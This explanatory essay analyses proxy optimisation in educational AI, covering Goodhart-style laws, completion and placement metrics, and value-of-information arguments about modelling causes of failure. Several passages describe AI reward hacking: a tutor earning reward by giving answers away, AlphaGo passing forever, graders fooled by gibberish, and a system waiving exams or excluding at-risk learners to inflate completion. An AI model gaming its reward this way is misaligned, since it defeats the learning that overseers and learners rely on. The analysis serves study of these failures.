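# Proxy optimisation in educational AI: how completion and test-score metrics can hide why learners fail

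## What is the claim, and what do success metrics record?

Proxy optimisation means improving a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for the goal people care about. In education the goal is learning, and the usual proxies are test scores, completion, graduation and job placement. All four are success metrics, meaning counts or scores of good outcomes. Governments judge schools and colleges by these metrics, and developers build teaching software to improve them.

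Suppose two courses each enrol 100 learners, of whom 70 complete. In the first, 25 of the 30 leavers lacked a prerequisite, such as fractions for an algebra course, and 5 lacked time. In the second, those numbers are reversed. Both courses have a completion rate of 70 percent, as they would however the leavers were divided between the two causes. A bridging module in fractions, if it kept every learner who needed it, would raise completion to 95 percent in the first course but only 75 percent in the second. Evening classes, if they kept every learner who lacked time, would raise it to 75 percent in the first and 95 percent in the second.

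The rate does not show the different reasons learners fail or leave, how common each reason is, or which remedy each one needs.

### The claim and the reasons behind it

*Failure Ontology* (Sun, Yi and Liu, 2026) argues that people who build learning systems have neglected the structure of failure for three reasons. First, institutions track graduation, completion and placement, but rarely keep structured records of the thinking that led students to fail, drop out or take a path that served them badly. Second, failure carries stigma, so individuals hesitate to describe their failures to researchers, and institutions hesitate to publish analyses of how their students failed. The third reason is optimisation pressure. Completion rates, test scores and placement statistics all measure success, and a system optimised on them, the paper argues, "has no incentive to model the structure of failure".

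Missing records and stigma both leave a college short of data, which it could partly fix by asking every leaver why they left and keeping the answers confidential. Optimisation pressure would remain, because even with those answers the college's rating would still depend on the 70 who finished. It is therefore the most far-reaching of the three reasons, and also the one that most needs evidence.

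Sun and colleagues assert the claim in two sentences, cite no study for it and report no experiment comparing a system trained on success metrics with one trained on anything else. Their case material comes from outside education: the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the American subprime mortgage crisis of 2008 and the health of several Chinese public figures. They leave validation on real datasets to a companion paper in preparation. Their one theorem compares learning from failure records with learning from success records, so it concerns data rather than incentives. They do say the obstacles can be overcome, and they name the dropout records of massive open online courses as a source that researchers could use.

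They look beyond schooling, at financial ruin, collapsing health and obsolete careers. They trace these failures to "Ontological Blind Spots", which are whole areas missing from a person's picture of the world, and sort the blind spots into four types. In domain blindness, an entire side of life is missing. In structural blindness, a person knows the relevant concepts but has never connected them as cause and effect. In weight blindness, a person can state the right principle when asked but never acts on it. In temporal blindness, the knowledge arrives too late to be of much use. They argue that each type needs its own remedy.

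That is the closest the paper comes to saying what a model of failure would contain, and it fits a learner who doesn't know fractions better than one who lacks time. Lack of time is not a blind spot, and it enters the framework only as part of the budget a person has for fixing a gap. Anyone who applies the claim to schools and courses needs a longer list of causes that includes money, illness, family duties and bad teaching.

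### Who is counted, and when

Every success metric depends on a rule about whom to count and on what date, and that rule greatly affects the result.

A test score records one learner's answers to a sample of questions on one day. A school's result is an average of those scores, or the share of pupils above a pass mark. Pupils who were absent, were exempt or had already left do not count towards it unless the rules treat a missing score as a failure. The share above a pass mark also does not show how far below it the other pupils scored, so a pupil who fell one mark short counts the same as one who understood nothing.

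A completion rate is the share of enrolled learners who finish a course or programme within a set period. The United States recently set a completion-rate rule for Workforce Pell Grants, federal aid for students in short job-training programmes. The final regulations, published in the Federal Register as *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), took effect on 20 July 2026. To qualify, a programme must have 70 percent of its participants finish within 150 percent of the normal time, according to the New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Workforce Pell Grant Final Rule Fact Sheet*. For a ten-week programme, the count closes at the end of week fifteen, so a learner who finishes in week sixteen counts the same as one who left on the first morning. The department's *Simplified Rule* lists the standard as temporary, for the academic years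 2026–27 to 2028–29.

Graduation rates follow a cohort through years of courses and record who holds the qualification by a deadline. The standard American high-school rate starts with the pupils who enter ninth grade together, adds those who transfer in, and removes those who transfer out, emigrate or die. Dropouts stay in the denominator, so the rate depends partly on how the school records pupils who leave. If 80 pupils in a cohort of 100 graduate, the rate is 80 percent. If the school records 10 of the other 20 as transfers, the rate becomes 80 out of 90, or 89 percent, even though what pupils learned hasn't changed.

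Job placement is the share of graduates who have work by a certain date. Under the Workforce Pell rule, at least 70 percent of graduates must be employed by the second quarter after they finish, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The calculation excludes people who never finished. It also excludes graduates who enrol in another educational programme during the measurement period. WCET's *Workforce Pell Final Rules* explains that this avoids penalising programmes whose students carry on studying, which is a sensible reason, but the exclusion also means that the rate is based on fewer graduates.

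The effects compound. Suppose 100 people enrol in such a programme and 70 finish on time. Ten of the 70 go on to further study, and 42 of the remaining 60 find jobs. The programme reports 70 percent completion and 70 percent placement and passes both standards, although only 42 of the 100 people who enrolled found jobs. The other 30 lower the completion rate but are not counted in the placement rate. Another test in the same rule caps tuition based on graduates' median earnings. According to the New Mexico fact sheet, that median covers only graduates who are working, so a graduate with no job does not lower it.

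None of this is dishonest, because some exclusions protect programmes from undeserved blame and any rate needs a cut-off. But the placement rate does not record why a graduate was not placed. A graduate who fails every interview for lack of skill lowers the rate by the same amount as one who lives in a town without vacancies.

### When the measure becomes a target

The figures so far describe what happened, as far as they go. A separate problem begins when people's money or reputation depends on them.

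The standard statement of that problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they targeted measures of the money supply that had kept a stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, a British economist with a long career at the Bank of England, argued at a conference in Sydney that year that a stable statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, published his paper in 1976.

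Goodhart did not intend his remark as a law. In an encyclopedia entry reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. The same entry notes that temptation affects the authorities who set a target as well as the people under it. The authorities want to show success, so they may choose to overlook manipulation they can see. Later users of the law often omit this point.

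A real correlation can break down when someone tries to use it to control an outcome. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

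The version most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the spread of audit through British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern, who was adapting the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, observed that the more everyone expects a British student to leave with an upper second-class degree, the less the degree helps to tell students apart. She also noted that such audits examine an institution's provision for education more than the education itself.

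The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same conclusion about social statistics, probably earlier, since versions of his law date from 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. Applying this to schools in the 1970s, he wrote that achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils know as long as teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. Once the scores become the aim of teaching, he argued, they no longer show reliably what pupils know, and they "distort the educational process in undesirable ways". Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal; the research on inflated test scores came later.

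Goodhart was thinking of banks and Campbell of public administration, but people have since applied the idea to software. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the name for cases where a useful metric is optimised so far that further optimisation is useless or harmful, no matter who or what does the optimising.

The claim in *Failure Ontology* is related to these laws but distinct from them. Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell describe a number that becomes unreliable under pressure. The 70 percent in the two courses may be accurate and still omit the causes of failure. Sun and colleagues connect this omission to the pressure, because if only the number counts, nobody gains by finding out what it leaves out. Much then depends on whether there is a shortcut, an action that raises the metric without producing any learning, whatever the cause of failure.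 For example, a course could raise its completion rate by counting everyone who opened the last lesson as having finished, without asking any leavers whether fractions or evenings were the problem.

### How software is trained on a score

For a college, "incentive" has its ordinary meaning. For a program it needs translating, and that takes some vocabulary.

Educational AI includes several kinds of system. A practice sequencer picks a learner's next exercise, usually using a student model, an internal estimate of what the learner knows and gets wrong. A language-model tutor explains and answers questions in conversation. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. A dropout predictor uses records such as grades, attendance and log-ins to estimate how likely each learner is to leave.

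Developers make these systems largely by training. A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Training changes them little by little to reduce a cost function J(θ), whose value is high when the model does badly by some chosen measure. In a dropout predictor, the cost reflects how far the predictions miss what past students did. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that Goodhart's law is more relevant than ever because the measure is by definition the target in this kind of training.

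A program has no interests, so "no incentive" can only mean that nothing in the training pushes its parameters in a certain direction. Training will tend to make the program distinguish learners who don't understand fractions from those who lack time if doing so lowers the loss, but the program may never learn to do this if it doesn't affect the loss.

Automatic essay graders show what a narrow measure can miss. Thomas and Uminsky describe software, used in at least 22 American states when they wrote, that mainly scored sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. It gave high scores to computer-generated gibberish if the words were sophisticated enough. Those graders are an older generation of software, but the objection is still made. Thomas (2026), in *I Don’t Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child*, argues that AI products often magnify an existing fault in schools, the habit of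 breaking a subject into small skills that are easy to test. The essay is by a parent and data scientist, and most of its examples come from classrooms rather than trials of software.

Makers of language-model tutors usually fine-tune a general model, which means that they continue its training on a smaller body of chosen material, such as transcripts of good tutoring. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the program receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes better-rewarded actions more likely in order to maximise the reward. A tutor might earn one point each time a learner gets the next question right. That point is a proxy, and the tutor could earn it by giving the answer away. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns a high reward in a way that its designer did not intend. Thomas and Uminsky mention a copy of the Go-playing program AlphaGo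 that learned to pass for ever when the rules allowed passing.

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of attempts, many of them bad, and few developers would want to make those attempts on children. They often use simulated students instead. These are programs, many of them language models, that play the learner, make mistakes, respond to hints and sit the test at the end. This is cheap and harms no one, but it adds a second proxy, because the reward now depends on how a simulated student behaves. If the simulated students fail only because they lack a prerequisite, the tutor's training will never include a learner who has run out of time.

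## When does raising a proxy stop serving the goal?

Raising a proxy often serves the goal. Pupils with higher scores usually know more, and an AI tutor rewarded for pupils' correct answers may teach them a good deal before training leads it to give the answers away. Economists and computer scientists have worked out mathematically when further gains in a proxy stop bringing gains in the goal. That point depends on how the proxy differs from the goal and how strongly the proxy is optimised.

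### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, so it affects every inexact measure. A college that admits the 20 highest scorers in an entrance test selects for both knowledge and luck on the day, so those 20 will on average know less than their scores suggest. If they sit a second test, their average will probably drop.

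In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose that among pupils who practise for up to an hour a day, those who practise longer learn more. An app that maximises practice time might push pupils to five hours, most of it spent on exercises they have already mastered. A teaching score can likewise be highest when the teaching is mere repetition. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional failures come from noise within the range already observed, whereas extremal failures occur outside that range and are harder to anticipate.

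Causal Goodhart occurs when the person using a measure changes it in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose scores correlate partly because test-taking skill helps pupils on both. If a teacher drills that skill, the correlation is likely to weaken. The teacher can also change the marks directly, which alters the score without affecting learning.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure for their own reasons. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests of basic skills to improve her performance rating. Altering marks counts as adversarial when the person being judged does it, and as causal when it is done by the person who relies on the measure.

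### How large the errors can get

The simplest mathematical model writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal (say, what a pupil knows) and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What should a college expect of a pupil who scores m? The two terms have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so each has the same expected share of m:

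E[G | M = m] = m/2

A pupil who scores 2 has an expected knowledge of 1. If the college admits the top 10 percent by score, their average score is 2.48 and their average knowledge is 1.24. Choosing the top 10 percent by knowledge itself, if that were possible, would give an average knowledge of 1.75. If the college admits only the top 1 percent by score, average knowledge rises to 1.88. Tougher selection keeps raising average knowledge, but by less than it raises average scores.

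*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this result to cases where the goal and the error depend on each other but are both still normal. If G has variance a, ξ has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal grows in proportion to the measure at the rate (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is 1/2 in the example above. As long as the goal varies more than the error, that rate is positive and the expected goal rises without limit. Within the selected group, however, the correlation between M and G shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. The top few are excellent as a group, but their ranking on M is a poor guide to which of them is best.

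The rate can turn negative if the error varies more than the goal and falls steeply as the goal rises. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the rate is −1/4. But such a measure would correlate negatively with knowledge before anyone selected on it, so an ordinary check of that correlation would reveal the problem.

Errors with heavy tails are more dangerous, because a measure can look excellent on ordinary data and still fail at the highest scores. A heavy-tailed distribution produces very large values far more often than a bell curve does. Suppose 1,000 pupils sit a test, and 5 pupils of average ability have seen the paper and score full marks. If a college admits the top 100, it gets 95 strong pupils and the 5 who cheated, but if it admits only the top 5, all of them cheated and they know no more than the average pupil.

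El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general version in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They assume that the goal G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the error has a power-law tail, with density falling as x^(−β) for β > 3. As the bar for selection rises, the average G of those selected first improves, then drops sharply, and ends where it would be without selection.

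This happens because, under a power law, errors that exceed x do so by x/(β − 2) on average. If β = 4 and the bar is at M = 10, candidates with G = 0 need an error of at least 10, and those who clear the bar average a score of 15. Candidates with G = 1 need an error of at least 9, and those who clear the bar average 14.5. Among candidates who clear the bar, higher scores therefore go with lower values of G.

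For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive once the fraction of candidates selected falls below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population. Even with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half the candidates could be counterproductive by this estimate. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

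Other tails give milder results. With an exponential error and the same evenly spread goal, the goal reaches a plateau and stays there. If both goal and error follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, M becomes an increasingly good guide at the top, because extreme scores then come mostly from extreme merit. If the error does, the correlation eventually turns negative, though in one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, this happened only when selecting about one in four million.

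Independence also limits the damage in all these cases. If the error is independent of the goal, a better candidate is always at least as likely to score above the cutoff as a worse one, so the selected group cannot be worse on average than a random draw. Without independence, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the 5 pupils who saw the paper were the weakest of the 1,000, since they had the most reason to look for it. A college that admits the 5 highest scorers would then admit the 5 weakest pupils.

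Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a result of this type, which they call "strong" Goodhart. They assume that the goal cannot fall below zero and that large errors occur mostly when the goal is small. As the bar m rises, the expected goal falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now stands for the thinness of the error's tail. Doubling a high bar divides the expected goal by about 4 if b is 3 and by about 8 if b is 4. A thinner tail helps when the error is independent of the goal, but here it makes the expected goal fall faster, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a small goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the expected goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

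Test scores have a maximum, so their errors cannot have a true power-law tail, and schools never reach the limit that the theorems describe. But the leaked exam paper shows that a few large errors can do the same damage within an ordinary mark scale.

### Two tasks and one bonus

In the college's case, the errors existed before any selection took place. Paying people by a measure also changes what they do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled how this happens. One of their main examples is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

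A teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. A test measures t₁ with some random error, and nothing measures t₂. The teacher receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured performance, and bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂) that depends on both efforts. The teacher adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it pays:

C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = 0

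Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of slightly more effort on each task. The zero means that teaching thinking skills brings no extra pay. The teacher still teaches some of them because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. Without this assumption, teachers would do nothing unless they were paid a bonus, so they would never have taught thinking skills and the bonus could not draw them away.

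The second equation fixes how the unmeasured task responds when the bonus raises the measured one:

change in t₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂) × change in t₁

C₁₂ measures how much harder thinking skills become to teach as the teacher works more on basic skills. C₂₂, which is always positive, measures how much harder they become to teach as the teacher works more on thinking skills themselves. If the two tasks compete for the teacher's time and energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus reduces t₂. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus increases work on both.

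Suppose a teacher's cost function is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 15(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours spent on basic skills and thinking skills. Without a bonus, the teacher spends 10 hours on each. With a bonus of 3, the teacher spends 14 hours on basic skills and 8 on thinking skills. If pupils benefit equally from an hour of either, they gain the equivalent of two hours. If an hour of thinking skills is worth three hours of basic skills, they lose the equivalent of two hours of basic skills. Test scores rise by the same amount in both cases.

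Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best size for the bonus:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the test's error, and C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for basic skills. The top line is the value of the basic skills gained minus the value of the thinking skills lost. It can be zero or negative even if the test is perfectly accurate, so a more accurate test of basic skills doesn't solve the problem. In the extreme case, the teacher divides one pool of effort between the two tasks and doesn't mind how it is split. Any bonus then moves all the effort to the tested task, so a fixed salary is best for an employer who needs both tasks done. Another solution is to split the work between two people, with strong incentives for the one whose tasks are easy to measure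 and fixed pay for the other.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. Suppose that correct answers and clear explanations matter equally, each with a true weight of 1, but the evaluation gives answers a weight of 2 and explanations a weight of 0. If the evaluation accounts for half of what drives the system's behaviour, the effective weights are the averages of the true and evaluation weights, 1.5 for answers and 0.5 for explanations. If quality grows with the square root of effort, a tutor with 10 units of effort then puts 9 into answers and 1 into explanations, although an even split would be best.

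Wang and Huang prove that, whatever the training method, dimensions outside the evaluation never get more than their ideal share of effort. They conclude that reward hacking is structural, not a bug that engineers can fix. That conclusion depends largely on their assumptions that a fixed budget makes every dimension compete with every other, and that each kind of quality depends only on the effort spent on it. The model therefore excludes tasks that help each other, such as when an explanation also produces more correct answers.

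### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an optimiser whose reward includes only some of the attributes that people care about, when all of them draw on shared resources. The arithmetic of their worked example can be applied to a school that values reading, mathematics, curiosity and well-being. The total value is the sum of the four levels, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The school does best with 5 on each, a total of 20.

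If the reward counts only reading and mathematics, and no attribute can fall below zero, the total can rise at first and then fall. Consider a school that starts with 2 each for reading and mathematics and 6 each for curiosity and well-being, a total of 16. It has slack to use up, so the total can initially climb, perhaps as far as 20. The optimiser then keeps trading curiosity and well-being for higher scores until both reach zero and reading and mathematics reach about 7.1 each. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

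Their main theorem shows that optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes total value below any given level if three conditions hold. First, the optimiser has to keep moving towards the highest reward it can reach. Second, any large enough change to the world, in whatever direction, has to be either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns on every attribute will usually ensure. Third, at least one omitted attribute has to be able to fall very far. In the school example, the floor of zero limited the loss to about 2 points. The theorem cannot settle whether curiosity or well-being has such a floor, because that depends on facts about children.

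Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find two remedies. The first is to make the optimiser leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, so that every gain in a suitably built reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a full list of what the reward omits. The second is to keep changing the reward so that it always covers the attributes where an extra unit of resource would add the most value. A school might reward reading until it has improved enough that work on writing would help more, and then reward writing instead. This works if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to revise the reward in time.

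### True reward that rises and then falls

In a small artificial world, researchers can specify both the true reward and the proxy and track them. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with grid mazes, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They generated a random true reward for each world, blended it in varying proportions with a second random reward to make proxies, and optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That share depends on how they mixed the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, but it does show that the drop is common but not universal.

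Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They represent a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state, as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction through the solid, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it slides along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the true reward. Similarly, extra test practice in a school uses up idle time first, then replaces other lessons once the timetable is full.

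This picture yields a rule for stopping early. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is one half, so training continues only while each step gains at least half the maximum. Such a step lies within 60 degrees of the proxy, and therefore within 90 degrees of any true reward the designer considers possible, so it can't lower that reward.

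The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. This is because it stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the designer underestimates the angle θ, the drop may be as large as with no rule at all.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that researchers have measured the same rise and fall when language models train against a learned reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as pressure on the proxy grows. Other shapes may exist outside those conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried a log-normal error, another skewed distribution with a long tail. In their computations,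 the goal rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable.

### Harmless proxies and the problem of knowing

Some imperfect proxies do no damage however hard anyone optimises them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If an examiner gives every pupil 5 marks too many, the order of the pupils stays the same, so a college that picks the highest marks picks the same people. The error would matter for a pass rate, since more pupils would clear a fixed pass mark. Karwowski and colleagues prove an equivalent result about rankings, that in the environments they study the angle between two rewards is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order.

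A seriously flawed proxy can be useful if the optimiser is weak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, which states that however little information designers can supply about the true reward, some proxy within that limit will improve on the status quo, provided the system's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. It also shows that a sufficiently capable system maximising such a proxy would cause a catastrophe.

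None of this lets a designer predict where the turning point lies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the tail results hold only for particular families of distributions. Because nobody can write down everything people want as a formula, nobody can know the tail of the error or find the turning point before reaching it. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation.

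Knowledge of one subject is much simpler to examine than the whole of human preferences. While scores are still rising, a school or the maker of a mathematics tutor can give a sample of learners a transfer test, made up of problems they haven't been taught or helped with. If scores rise but transfer results don't, the extra points no longer reflect learning that learners can use elsewhere. The check works only while nobody's pay and no program's reward depends on the transfer test.

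## Does a system rewarded for success have a reason to model failure?

Sun and colleagues blame metrics that count successes, but taken literally, that is a weak reason for their claim. A learner either completes a course or does not, so a program that predicts a 70 percent chance of completion also predicts a 30 percent chance of failure. The usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction is −log p if the learner completes and −log(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted chance of completion. Swapping the labels "completed" and "dropped out" and replacing every p with 1 − p leaves the total loss unchanged, so training treats the two descriptions alike. Similarly, a college would not change anyone's incentives by changing its target from "at least 70 percent complete" to "at most 30 percent leave".

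Neither label records the cause of the outcome. If learners who lack a prerequisite and learners who lack time each have a 20 percent chance of completing, a predictor that gives all of them 20 percent does as well as one that tells the two groups apart. If the chances were 10 and 30 percent, separating the groups would reduce prediction error. But the predictor would then have learned two levels of risk, which are not enough to determine which remedy a learner needs.

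A system that also chooses remedies is in a different position, because the right choice may depend on the cause.

### What knowing the cause is worth

Decision theory measures this as the value of information, which is how much learning a fact before deciding improves the best result a decision-maker can expect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure to analyse what an AI system has an incentive to do. It represents the system's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with one node for the system's decision, one for its reward and others for facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the system observes that fact before deciding.

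An observation X is "material" if removing its arrow lowers the highest expected reward the system can reach:

V*(without X) < V*(with X)

For a fact that the system does not observe, the analyst adds an arrow from the fact to the decision and applies the same test. If the fact is then material, it has value of information. The test works only for facts that the decision cannot change, such as what a learner knew on the first day. By this test, a system has an incentive to model a cause of failure if knowing that cause would raise the best reward it can get.

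Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their example, race affects which high school a pupil attended, the school affects the pupil's education and so the grade, and gender affects neither. The prediction improves if the predictor knows the school, but not if it knows the gender. Once the predictor has the school, race has no value of information. If the university hides the school, race becomes useful. Similarly, a teacher's note that a learner lacks a prerequisite may add nothing for a tutor that already has the learner's answers to a good fractions quiz.

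A predictor that uses a pupil's school still responds indirectly to race, since a pupil of another race might have gone to a different school. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. Similarly, a tutor could respond to lack of time by offering shorter lessons to learners who log in late at night, without containing anything that a teacher could read as a list of causes.

The diagram can rule out an incentive, because a fact has zero value if nothing connects it with the reward once the other observations are taken into account. If a connection remains, the value may be positive or zero, depending on the numbers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not compare the strength of incentives and that the analyst must already know the causal links.

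Suppose that, of 100 learners at risk of leaving a course, 50 lack a prerequisite and 50 lack time. In each group, 20 percent would finish unaided. A bridging module raises completion to 60 percent among those who lack the prerequisite, and evening classes raise it to 60 percent among those who lack time. Neither helps the other group. The system chooses one action for each learner and earns one point for each learner who completes the course.

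| Action | Finish, of 50 who lack the prerequisite | Finish, of 50 who lack time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Bridging module for all | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Evening classes for all | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Matching remedy for each | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Waived exam for all | 45 | 45 | 90 |

Without the option in the last row, a system that cannot tell the groups apart gets at most 40 learners through, while one that can tell them apart gets 60. Knowing the cause adds 20 completions, so a system rewarded only for success has a strong reason to model failure. If the system can also waive the final exam, completion rises to 90 percent in both groups. The best total is then 90 whether or not the system knows the cause, so it no longer gains any completions by modelling failure.

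### When the claim holds

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let p be the chance of completing with the matching remedy and q the chance with the wrong one, the same for both groups. Let a be the share of learners with the commoner cause, and s the chance of completing through a shortcut. Then

value of knowing the cause = max(p, s) − max(ap + (1 − a)q, s)

In the example, p is 0.6, q is 0.2 and a is 0.5, so knowing the cause is worth 20 completions per hundred. A shortcut that gets 40 percent or fewer through doesn't change that value. One that gets 50 percent through halves it to 10, and one that gets 60 percent through removes it. A shortcut therefore only has to match what careful diagnosis would achieve to remove the reason for diagnosing, and it will often take fewer resources.

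Such an action is attractive because the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on the difficulty of the exam, meaning that it can earn more reward by influencing that difficulty. The difficulty lies on a path from the system's decision to its reward. If an outside body sets the exam and requires everyone to sit it, the path disappears, and knowing the cause is again worth 20 completions, even though the reward still depends only on successes.

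Knowing the cause can also be worthless for harmless reasons. A college that can afford both the module and the evening classes for everyone gets 60 learners through without finding out who needed which. It has no incentive to diagnose, and its learners lose nothing, although it spends more than it has to. If no available remedy helps either group, p equals q and the value of knowing the cause is again zero, at least until someone develops a remedy worth matching to learners.

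A system can also avoid diagnosis by excluding learners who are likely to fail. Suppose the course also has 100 learners who are not at risk, 90 of whom finish. If each at-risk learner gets the matching remedy, 150 out of 200 learners finish, a completion rate of 75 percent. If all the at-risk learners are turned away before the count begins, 90 out of 100 finish, or 90 percent. Exclusion requires a good model of who will fail, but not of why. It is rewarded only when the reward depends on the completion rate, since a college paid for each completion would prefer 150 to 90.

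Even without shortcuts or exclusion, the incentive may be small. As long as no shortcut beats the remedies, the formula reduces to (1 − a)(p − q), the share of learners with the rarer cause times the gain from treating them correctly. If 90 percent of at-risk learners lack the prerequisite, giving everyone the module gets 56 of 100 through, and knowing each learner's cause adds only 4 more. A college that must interview every learner to get those 4 through may reasonably decide against the interviews.

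The claim is therefore false when five conditions are all met: remedies work differently for different causes, the system cannot give every learner every remedy, no shortcut works as well as the remedy that matches the cause, the count includes everyone who starts, and the extra completions are worth more than the resources diagnosis uses. The claim holds when any one of these conditions is clearly not met. Even when all five are met, the value of information describes the best policy available to the system, and training may stop at a worse one.

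### Must a capable system learn a model anyway?

Some theorists argue that sufficiently capable systems must model the world they act in, whatever the reward. These theorists study agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, and measure performance by regret, the shortfall from the best possible result.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent with low regret across a large set of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. They conclude that training an agent for reward across many environments gives it an incentive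 to learn a causal model, which is nearly the opposite of what Sun and colleagues claim.

The proof uses the points at which an agent's choices change. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, by Ceriscioli and Mohan, includes a small example whose arithmetic also applies to a course. Suppose a system guesses why learners are struggling and earns a point for each correct guess. In one college, 70 percent of struggling learners lack a prerequisite and 30 percent lack time, so the best fixed guess is the prerequisite. An experimenter then replaces a growing share of the group with learners who lack time. The best guess switches when the original learners make up 5/7 of the group, because 70 percent of 5/7 is one half. The 70 percent can therefore be calculated from the point where the guesses switch, so a system that switches at the right point in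 every such experiment must contain that information in some form.

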